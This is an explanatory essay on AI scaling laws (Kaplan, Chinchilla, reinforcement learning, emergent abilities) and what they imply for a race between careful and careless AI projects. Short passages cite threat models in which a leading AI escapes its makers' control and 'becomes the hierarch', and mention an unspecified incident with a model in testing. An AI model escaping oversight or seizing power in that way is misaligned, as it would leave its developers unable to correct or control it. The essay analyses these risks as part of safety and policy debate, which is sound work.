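# Whether AI capability scales with compute, and what that implies for a race between aligned and unaligned projects

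## The argument from compute to the winner of the race

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text, prove theorems and operate software have become more capable as developers have used more computation to build them. Some people infer that whoever has the most computation will have the best AI, that this lead will last or grow, and that it may eventually give its holder power over everyone else. On this view, humanity's future would then depend on whether that one AI does what its makers want. Heads of AI companies, politicians and safety researchers all appeal to parts of this argument when they debate whether to race, though seldom to the same parts.

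### Training and compute

A language model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable settings, called parameters. Training starts with arbitrary settings and a large body of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or fragments of words). The model receives a stretch of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, its error on that token, called the loss, is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is one half and 2.3 when p is one tenth. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the process on more text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and found that the average loss fell smoothly as the models, the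 text and the computation grew together.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), in essence one addition or multiplication. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so by Kaplan and colleagues' count a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Calculating the corrections takes about 4N more. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks such figures, gives the reason: in each layer of the network the computer has to find how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, and either calculation is about as long as the prediction itself. That makes 6N per token, and for D tokens of training text

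training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters, and Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives its training compute as 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. They meant Chinchilla's compute to match that of an older model, Gopher, which they put at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, an eighth below their figure, which is a fair indication of how exact such estimates are.

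One can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. With Epoch AI's averages for 2021 (a peak of 3.66 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, of which large language models use about 30%), a thousand chips would take about 62 days to match Chinchilla's training compute. Training runs have since grown much larger. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times Chinchilla's figure, was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

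Running a finished model, called inference, also uses compute, about 2N operations per token, or 140 billion for each token that Chinchilla produces. Inference, training and the experiments that precede a big training run all draw on the same stock of chips. "The project with the most compute" can therefore mean the one with the largest single training run or the one with the most chips, and the two measures can give very different impressions. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its model V3 cost about $6 million. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the 50,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly owned cost around $1 billion.

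Better methods get more capability from the same amount of compute. In Amodei's illustration, a twofold improvement lets a developer spend $5 million to reach a score on a coding task that used to cost $10 million. Effective compute is compute multiplied by such gains, and it can be used to compare models from different years.

### Aligned projects, careful projects and leads

A project is aligned if its AI both does what its developers intend and does not work against people. An AI police force that obeyed a dictator perfectly would meet only the first condition.

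A careful project gives up some speed to try to make its AI aligned. It may delay a release, or use chips for safety research instead of training a larger model. This sacrifice is called the alignment tax. Outsiders can often see whether a project makes it, but they have a much harder time seeing whether the resulting AI is aligned. A careless project might, with luck, end up with an aligned system while a careful one does not. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, presents Anthropic as a company that tries to build carefully and still succeed commercially. Yet Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, counts an episode with Anthropic's model Mythos among the incidents in testing that strengthened the case for better safeguards. People who say that "the aligned project" should win the race usually mean a careful project, since that is all anyone can identify beforehand.

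A lead is the distance between the first project and the next, and its size depends on whether it is measured in compute, time or capability, meaning what the systems can do on a stated test. In January 2025 Amodei compared DeepSeek with the major American companies in all three ways. He guessed that DeepSeek's stock of chips was within a factor of two or three of what those companies had, and he judged its V3 model to be level with American models seven to ten months older. The capability gap varied by test. By his account, V3 came close to the best American models on some important tasks but stayed well behind on real-world programming. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, bases a policy argument on the choice of unit, holding that the real American edge over China is having about nine times the AI compute, not a few months' lead in research.

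### The five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Capability rises predictably with compute.
2. So the project with the most compute has the most capable AI.
3. That project's lead lasts or widens.
4. A wide enough lead lets its holder prevail over all other projects, or hold them back.
5. So the outcome depends on whether the leading project's AI is aligned.

The practical conclusion that people often draw is that careful projects should get ahead and stay ahead.

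Amodei's essay of January 2025 contains the first four steps almost in order. He argues that scaling up training gives smoothly better results, all else equal. AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips, so a country that cannot get the chips will not have such AI. Because AI systems can eventually help to make better AI systems, a temporary lead might become durable, and the United States and its allies might then hold a commanding position in the world. He hedges the third step, calling it unclear whether such a one-sided world would last. His argument concerns which countries have the AI, and alignment plays no part in it.

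Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, found the same sequence in the statements of many experts and named it the dominance doctrine. They point out that it assumes the builders of a superintelligent AI will be able to control it. The rival "extinction doctrine" has much the same expectations about how fast and how far AI will progress, but rejects that assumption. Premise 5 is what the dominance doctrine becomes once control is in doubt. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue in the vocabulary of international relations that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the anarchy among nations with a hierarchy, but an AI that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch".

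The steps follow from one another less securely than the numbering suggests. Premise 2 follows from premise 1 only if competitors use their compute about equally well, which they may not. Chinchilla had the same compute budget as Gopher but used a smaller model and more text, and it outperformed Gopher on a large range of tests. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) directly attacks premise 3, calling it the "Durable Lead Assumption" and arguing that advantages in AI erode quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), dispute the next step. They doubt that anyone will gain a decisive lead, partly because rival states can steal models or use sabotage.

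The best-known statement of the practical conclusion is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He argues that a project with a two-year lead can "cash in" part of it, for instance by pausing for six months at a critical point or moving a large share of its compute to alignment research, while a project with a two-month lead can do neither. This is a reason to want the leader to be careful and well ahead. It is a reason to race only if care does raise the chance of alignment, a careful project can gain the lead without becoming less careful, and its efforts do not simply make everyone else go faster. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, ranks a victory of "the good guys" second, behind cooperation among all developers on making AI safe. It adds that the question made no practical difference at the time of writing, before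 the release of GPT-5, because nobody knew how to align an AI.

### Two origins

The idea that the race could have a single winner predates the idea that compute determines the winner. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that critics later summarized this scenario as one project building one AI that improves itself without outside help until nobody can resist it.

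Hardware may not be the scarce input. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, in which one participant expected that when a new AI technique arrived, many times the hardware it needed would already exist. Another thought it possible that the world already had enough hardware and lacked only the right algorithm. On either view, the project that first found the right technique would win the race.

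The results in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper changed what a lead in AI depends on. If a developer can forecast a model's loss from its size, data and compute, then it can largely buy progress, and outsiders can estimate who is buying the most. Amodei co-wrote that paper, and five years later he argued that access to chips would determine whether one side or two had the most powerful AI.

The two halves of the argument have separate origins, so evidence for one does not carry over to the other. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* compares stealth bombers with the atomic bomb. When the United States developed stealth bombers, its rivals had slightly worse planes, but when it developed the atomic bomb they had nothing similar, because there is no slightly worse atomic bomb that destroys half a city. If AI is like the bomber, capability could track compute perfectly and one project could lead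 for twenty years, while its competitors carried on with somewhat weaker systems. Conversely, whatever dominance the bomb gave the United States in 1945 did not come from a lead in AI compute. In the 2014 discussion, one participant thought the early American monopoly might have been enough for world domination; another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Most of the careful measurement in this field concerns premise 1, and improving it could not show that a lead in AI would resemble the bomb.

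### Three races

The word "race" covers at least three contests, with different runners and different prizes.

AI companies compete for customers and revenue. As in most industries, coming second in this race is unpleasant but survivable. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of cars. Benz and Ford got rich, but Toyota and Tesla came much later and matter as much today, and every developed country has cars.

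States compete for military and economic power. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. In September 2026 President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The fear here is of premise 4, with a foreign government holding the lead.

The race between aligned and unaligned AI is over whether an aligned system reaches a dangerous level of capability before an unaligned one does. The same company could produce either, so a company can beat its competitors, or a country its rivals, and still lose this race. Premise 5 applies only to this race. Astral Codex Ten complains that many people treat the race with China as if it had the urgency of this one. They dismiss alignment by saying that AI is an ordinary technology, then refuse any delay by saying that the race must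 be won, though no one has to win a race for an ordinary technology.

The races do affect each other. Kumari describes how Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to slow down so that safety measures can keep up, but also wants those countries to stay ahead of China, so the size of their lead limits how much time the companies can spend on safety. But a figure that is right for one race can mislead in another. Parrack's ratio of nine to one compares the compute of the United States with that of China. No single American company has the whole American share, and one objection he considers is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If three American companies held equal shares, each would have three times China's total but no lead over the other two.

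## How prediction error and reasoning improve with compute

The best evidence for the first premise, that capability rises predictably with compute, comes from measurements of loss. Loss is a model's error in predicting the next token. Researchers train many small models and fit a formula relating loss to model size, the amount of training text and compute. They can then use the formula to predict the loss of models nobody has trained yet. The two papers that established this practice gave developers conflicting advice on how to use their compute.

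### The 2020 laws

The smallest model that Kaplan and colleagues trained had only 768 parameters, about a two-millionth of the largest. Their text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. When text was plentiful and only the number of parameters N held a model back, its loss followed

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

This is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor. Doubling the model's size multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The exponent was 0.095 when the amount of text was the constraint, and 0.050 for compute divided as well as possible between a larger model and more training. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, with no sign of deviation at the upper end.

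The design of the network made little difference. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40, with the number of parameters fixed, and the loss barely changed. The LSTM, an older type of network, did fall behind the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) when a prediction depended on a long stretch of earlier text. Models trained only on web pages also improved on books and Wikipedia at nearly the same rate, though their loss on this unfamiliar text stayed higher by a roughly constant amount.

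Kaplan and colleagues also found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five and a half times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice, training GPT-3, Gopher and a model with 530 billion parameters on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

### Chinchilla

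Hoffmann and colleagues tested that advice with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one method, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models could not make use of all the text and larger ones ran out of compute before training on enough of it. This method and two others found that the best model size and the best amount of text both grow roughly as C^0.5, so ten times the compute should go into a model about three times larger and about three times as much text.

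They summarised their runs in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms are the reducible loss, one from having only N parameters and the other from training on only D tokens. The fitted values are E = 1.693, A = 406.4, α = 0.339, B = 410.7 and β = 0.285.

The formula gives Gopher a size penalty of 0.05 and a text penalty of 0.22, which means Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Its penalties are 0.09 and 0.14, and the total loss falls from 1.97 to 1.92. By the same fit, a model with the right balance of size and text could have matched Gopher's loss with less than a third of the compute. Chinchilla also did better on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects,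 scoring 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. A project that divided its compute badly between size and text could therefore lose a threefold advantage in compute, although Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two large runs to compare and none at intermediate scales.

### Why the two papers disagreed

Much of the conflict arose because the teams counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out of N the parameters in the embedding, a table that turns each token in a language model's vocabulary into a list of numbers. This makes little difference for a large model, but in a model with ten million other parameters, the embedding accounts for about half the total.

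In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models in Kaplan's range of sizes, and counted their parameters without embeddings. The best model size appeared to grow with compute, C, as C^0.74 to C^0.78, close to Kaplan's C^0.73. They then trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy between the two scaling laws to Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the adjustments during training, but in these small experiments switching between the two teams' schedules moved the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49.

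The papers also report different exponents for how fast the loss falls with compute, mainly because they treat the term E differently. Kaplan's exponent is 0.05 to 0.06, depending on the version of the fit, while Chinchilla's is at least 0.155. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve to the whole loss, as though enough compute could bring it to zero (they knew that it could not), whereas the Chinchilla exponent describes only the part above E. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's kind of curve to their simulated models, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069. Two claims about the returns to compute can therefore differ threefold in the exponent because one describes the whole loss and the other only the part above E.

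The constants remain uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues gave one exponent an error range only a thousandth wide. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed part of the data and disputed such ranges. Its fit puts E at 1.82 instead of 1.69. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that borrows from both older ones. On one large collection of runs, this formula cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds, though it did only slightly better than Chinchilla's at the longest range. The broad pattern has survived these revisions, but forecasts of the loss far beyond existing runs still depend on the choice of formula.

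### What ten times the compute buys

If developers always choose the best balance of size and text, the loss depends on compute alone. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version of the Chinchilla fit:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, C^(−0.155) is 10^(−3.72), or 0.00019, and multiplying by 1070 gives a reducible loss of 0.20. The last column below converts the total loss into the (geometric) average probability that the model assigns to the actual next token.

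| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.20 | 1.90 | 14.9% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.14 | 1.84 | 15.8% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.10 | 1.80 | 16.5% |

With unlimited compute the probability would reach only 18.3%, because the irreducible loss of 1.7 remains.

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.155), or about 0.70. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or nearly 90, times the compute. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show that the error rate on a simple task falls by the same factor. If the reducible loss per token is L and an answer needs T tokens, all of which must be right, the chance of a fully correct answer is about e^(−LT). When LT is small, the error rate is roughly LT, so halving it requires halving L. This calculation treats the tokens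 as independent, which real reasoning steps seldom are.

The factor of 90 is uncertain. The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give an exponent of 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute. With either set of constants, a project with twice its rival's training compute and equally good methods would have only about a tenth less reducible loss.

### Are these poor returns?

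Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued in January 2025 that the scaling laws show extremely poor returns. Kaplan's graphs look like steady progress because both axes are logarithmic and the software stretched each line from corner to corner. On the graph for compute, the loss halves, from 6 to 3, while compute grows a millionfold. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the exponent of 0.050 means that compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the compute it needs grows much faster than the third power. Ord also points to the successive GPT models, each of which used about 70 times the compute of the one before. In most fields, people who put in 70 times the resources would expect a visible improvement, and they would worry if the next improvement required another 70-fold increase.

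The 20th power overstates the case somewhat because it includes loss that nothing can remove. For the reducible part alone, the power is about 6.5, which is still very steep. Ord gives the training compute as roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. A well-proportioned model would have a reducible loss of 0.48, 0.25 and 0.13 at those three levels. Each new generation would therefore nearly halve the reducible loss, which helps explain why people found the GPT models so impressive.

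The usual reply is that inputs grew fast enough to make up for diminishing returns. Ord cites estimates that training compute grew about fourfold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three a year, so effective compute grew about twelvefold a year. At that rate, a 90-fold increase takes less than two years, compared with more than three from growth in compute alone. But Ord argues that better algorithms have so far reduced the compute needed to reach every point on the curve without making the curve less steep, and that the fourfold yearly rise in compute is an expense, however impressive the logistics.

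CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. Extending the trend to a trillion dollars gave only 90%. But record scores had already passed that level when CSET wrote, because people had found better ways to use existing models. The trend shows the effect of changing only one input, and in practice several change together.

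Ord and the optimists disagree more about the value of systems at the upper end of the curve than about the curve itself. He accepts that a system able to do much of the world's paid work could repay enormous costs, and that financial returns might grow faster than spending even if technical measures improve slowly. He adds that this would favour a small number of developers, each investing as much as it could. Developers in a race may therefore still have a strong incentive to get ahead despite poor technical returns, although gaining even a small advantage in loss through compute alone is very expensive.

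### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

All of this concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers now also spend large amounts of compute at two later stages. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. At inference, a reasoning model can write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A response 30 times as long takes about 30 times as much compute for every query.

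The effects of RL training and inference compute are connected, because RL teaches a model to make good use of a longer chain of thought. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* tries to separate them. It estimates that a gain that takes 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much RL compute, or twice as many orders of magnitude.

Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI released with o1, its first reasoning model. They plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, against the compute used for RL training and for inference. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord reads both as logarithmic and as covering a factor of about 100. Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL slope is about half as steep, so a gain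 that takes 100 times as much inference compute would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later OpenAI chart, which adds o1's successor o3, is consistent with this, showing the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

Ord then compares both with pretraining. By earlier estimates, using 1,000 times the inference compute improves performance about as much as using 100 times the training compute, which is roughly the step from one GPT model to the next. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, the same step through RL alone would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

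Scaling up RL nevertheless added little to total training compute at first, because developers had been using so little RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) notes that the RL stage of DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase takes the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. Ord reads a company chart as showing that xAI had reached this point with its model Grok 4 in July 2025.

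Ord's ratio is weakest in its data, which come from one company's models and mostly from one mathematics test, and he had to infer the scale of the key charts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence on RL scaling is thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. The falling cost weakens Ord's conclusion more than his ratio, because long chains of reasoning may be expensive for the newest model but affordable a year later.

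Measurements on other models suggest that there may be no single ratio to find. Khatri and colleagues describe the gains from RL with an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R is the share of problems solved, R₀ its starting value, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and B sets how quickly it arrives. The slope that Ord measured would then be the slope of the middle of such a curve. It would flatten near the ceiling, and different training methods have different ceilings. Some methods that look better with little compute end up worse with a lot. In RL, then, a project with a better recipe might beat a rival that has more compute, which is a problem for the step from the first premise to the second.

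Later work has made RL more predictable, though only for small increases in compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which the score rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of compute. Both fit the observed runs very closely, and the flattening usually appears only beyond the budgets that most researchers can afford. Extrapolation to up to twice the compute was highly reliable in mathematics and less reliable in coding and planning. By comparison, one of the Chinchilla methods used runs of at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to choose the size of a model with nearly 200 times that budget. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings follow power laws as RL compute grows, so developers can at least plan their runs.

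Chess puzzles allow a cleaner test, because researchers can train small models from scratch and control both pretraining and RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models of 20 million to 680 million parameters and found that the best share of compute for RL rose with total compute when a model had one attempt at each puzzle. When it had 16 attempts and needed only one success, RL helped less, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. One plausible explanation is that RL mainly makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already reach with some luck. The first result is more encouraging for RL than Ord's account, though models this small may be a poor guide to large ones. None of these studies gives a new estimate of how RL compute trades off against inference compute, so the two-to-one figure still rests on OpenAI's charts.

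Repeated attempts that take little compute also change how a developer should pretrain. Chinchilla's proportions are best for a model that answers each question once. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) accounts for the compute needed to draw many answers and the benefit of doing so, and finds that developers should then train on more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends. If much of the progress does come from inference, the size of the largest training run becomes a worse guide to which project is ahead, and the total stock of chips becomes a better one, because a project needs compute for inference every time it uses the model.

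### Why the laws hold

Kaplan and Hoffmann found their formulas by fitting curves, and nobody could explain at the time why the loss should follow a power law or what determined the exponent. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the case where the amount of text is the only constraint.

Their argument starts from how far back a model can usefully look. The statistical link between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows, roughly as n^(−β). A model that learns from P tokens also faces random noise in its estimates of these links, of a size that shrinks as P^(−1/2). It can learn a link only where the signal exceeds the noise. Setting the two equal gives the longest useful distance, which grows as P^(1/(2β)). Seeing further back makes the next token less uncertain, and the remaining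 uncertainty falls towards its floor as n^(−γ). Putting the two together, the reducible loss should fall as

P^(−γ/(2β)).

Both γ and β are properties of the text, so the theory has no adjustable constants. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ at 0.325 for a collection of simple children's stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. For both, the predicted slope agreed well with the losses of models they trained from scratch. The theory assumes that a network quickly learns whatever lies within its useful distance, and they expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks.

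If this is right, projects that train good deep networks on the same text will get the same slope, and they can't change it with small design changes. The result covers only small models and isn't directly about compute.

A popular older explanation for why the loss follows a power law was that language is full of power laws, such as the one relating a word's frequency to its rank. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested this using data without power laws. They built a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, generated sequences by following links at random, and trained small transformers to predict the next point. The loss still followed power laws in both model size and amount of data. So a scaling law can appear without power laws in the data, although they can still explain the exponent in language, as Cagnetta and colleagues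 propose.

Barkeshli and colleagues also reproduced the main language results using networks with only two layers and a context of 100 tokens. Such networks have little room for extended reasoning. Loss can evidently fall smoothly even when learning is quite shallow, which is a reason not to treat a smooth curve as evidence of deep understanding. Barkeshli and colleagues also criticise the standard Chinchilla formula, which often fits the runs markedly worse than other methods and has little theory behind it.

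### What could end them

Even if the scaling laws hold, scaling can stop helping when a developer runs short of an input, most obviously text. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best amount of training text grows with the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues projected 21 trillion tokens for a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 216 trillion for one of 1.3 × 10²⁸, about 150 times the amount used to train Chinchilla. By their formula, a model of unlimited size trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a text penalty of 0.14. A well-proportioned run reaches the same total penalty with only 10²⁵ FLOP. Beyond that point, using extra compute to train a larger model on the same text would barely reduce prediction error.

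This calculation assumes that developers use each piece of text once, as Hoffmann and colleagues did in their runs. Developers could also repeat text or have models generate new material. RL already produces its own training data by letting the model attempt problems. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether their curve applies to data generated this way, since it describes models getting closer to matching a fixed body of human writing. The slope for new data might be better or worse.

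Chips and electricity set a harder limit, because even modest gains require enormous quantities of hardware. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would occupy nearly three million chips for a year at the speed an average AI chip of 2021 reached in practice. Newer chips are faster, but each further 30% cut in reducible loss takes ten times as much compute. In an extreme case, Ord roughly estimates that a full GPT-sized step through RL alone would require replacing each of the 200,000 chips xAI used to train Grok 4 with five data centres as large as the one that trained it, and using five years' worth of the world's electricity.

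The project with the most compute would run short of text first, because it needs the most text to train on. It would then have to put its surplus compute into RL, inference or research, where the returns are harder to predict. A power shortage would affect any project that had failed to secure a supply, whether or not it had the most compute.

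## Whether lower prediction error means greater ability

The scaling laws describe loss, but premise 1 is about capability. Loss is prediction error averaged over every token in a text. A model can predict many of those tokens from grammar alone, and the few that depend on a correct sum or a sound inference hardly affect the average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can have the same average loss with their errors spread differently over the tokens, so they may differ in what they can do.

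Loss is still a good guide to ability among models trained on the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that such models have the same abilities at the same loss, whatever their size, design or even tokenizer. But competing projects train on different collections of text. Comparing their models by loss requires measuring it on a common text, and the choice of text can change the result. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two public collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a passage, both kinds of model did equally well at a given loss when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models looked much better when it was measured on computer code. On another test, changing the text used to measure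 loss reversed which collection looked better. To find out which of two projects is ahead, one therefore has to test what their models can do.

### From one token to a whole task

Fogelson and colleagues combine the power law for loss with their estimate of the chance that every token in an answer is right. For an answer of T tokens, this gives

accuracy = e^(−A × C^(−α) × T),

where C is compute and A and α are constants. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this is an S-shaped curve. With little compute, accuracy is near zero because a long answer almost always contains a mistake. It climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near 100%.

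Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time, one mistake ruins the whole task, and mistakes are independent. The loss per step is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. The table below assumes that this loss falls at Chinchilla's rate, by 30% for every tenfold increase in compute. The last column gives the length of task that the model completes half the time.

| Compute | One step | 10 steps | 50 steps | Length at even odds |
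|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 90.0% | 35% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 100 units | 95.0% | 60% | 8% | 13 steps |
| 10,000 units | 97.5% | 78% | 28% | 27 steps |
| 1 million units | 98.8% | 88% | 54% | 56 steps |
| 100 million units | 99.4% | 94% | 74% | 114 steps |

A project with 100 times its rival's compute would be five percentage points better at single steps and about 15 times as likely to finish a 50-step task. The model is crude because it ignores a capable system's ability to notice and repair mistakes, but it explains why a small improvement in loss can greatly increase the chance of finishing a long task.

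Measured scores do follow S-curves as compute increases, at least on average. Fogelson and colleagues report that Owen (2024) fitted such curves to results on MMLU and BIG-Bench. MMLU, on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench contains more than 200 tasks.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how good a finished model can get with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 that they tested themselves, and estimated the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of compute. An S-curve in log compute fit this upper boundary about as well as a more flexible curve did. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the attainable scores were 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level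 science questions.

They then fitted curves to one period's models and checked the curves against the next period's models. On four of the six tests, the share of new models above the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended share. Compute predicted scores less well for models straight from pretraining, where a model with more compute often scored lower than one with less. Later training evidently brings out abilities that the pretrained model has but does not reliably use.

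These results support premise 1 less than they first appear to. A flat line that ignored compute had only about a quarter more error than the S-curve on later models. The S-curve also describes the best models at each level of compute, and most projects fall below it.

### Sudden abilities

If an ability improved along a gentle S-curve, developers could see it coming. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of apparent exceptions. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extending the small models' results would not have predicted it. On an arithmetic test with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then did clearly better at 2 × 10²² FLOP. Neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat chance on a test of whether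 a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers had suggested that its design might be the reason, but Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design, later beat chance with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

In a race, jumps like these could mean that a modest lead in compute gives one project an ability its rivals lack entirely, and neither side would know beforehand.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. All-or-nothing scoring turns a steady fall in the error per token into a sudden rise in the score, as in the 50-step column of the table. Short tests exaggerate the jump because they can miss low success rates. A model with a 0.5% chance of answering each question correctly would get zero on a 100-question test about three times in five, and would seem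 to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by rescoring the same GPT-3 answers. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring the whole sum to be right, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest models beat chance. More than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence on BIG-Bench used one of two all-or-nothing scores. They also created "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by picking a harsh enough score.

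Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even in small models whose scores did not. They doubted that the lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps in scores, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to credit.

Later work suggests that some of the jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Accuracy began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain level, and the same was true of two continuous scores, including the probability that the model gave to the right answer. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve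 at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers, however the task is scored.

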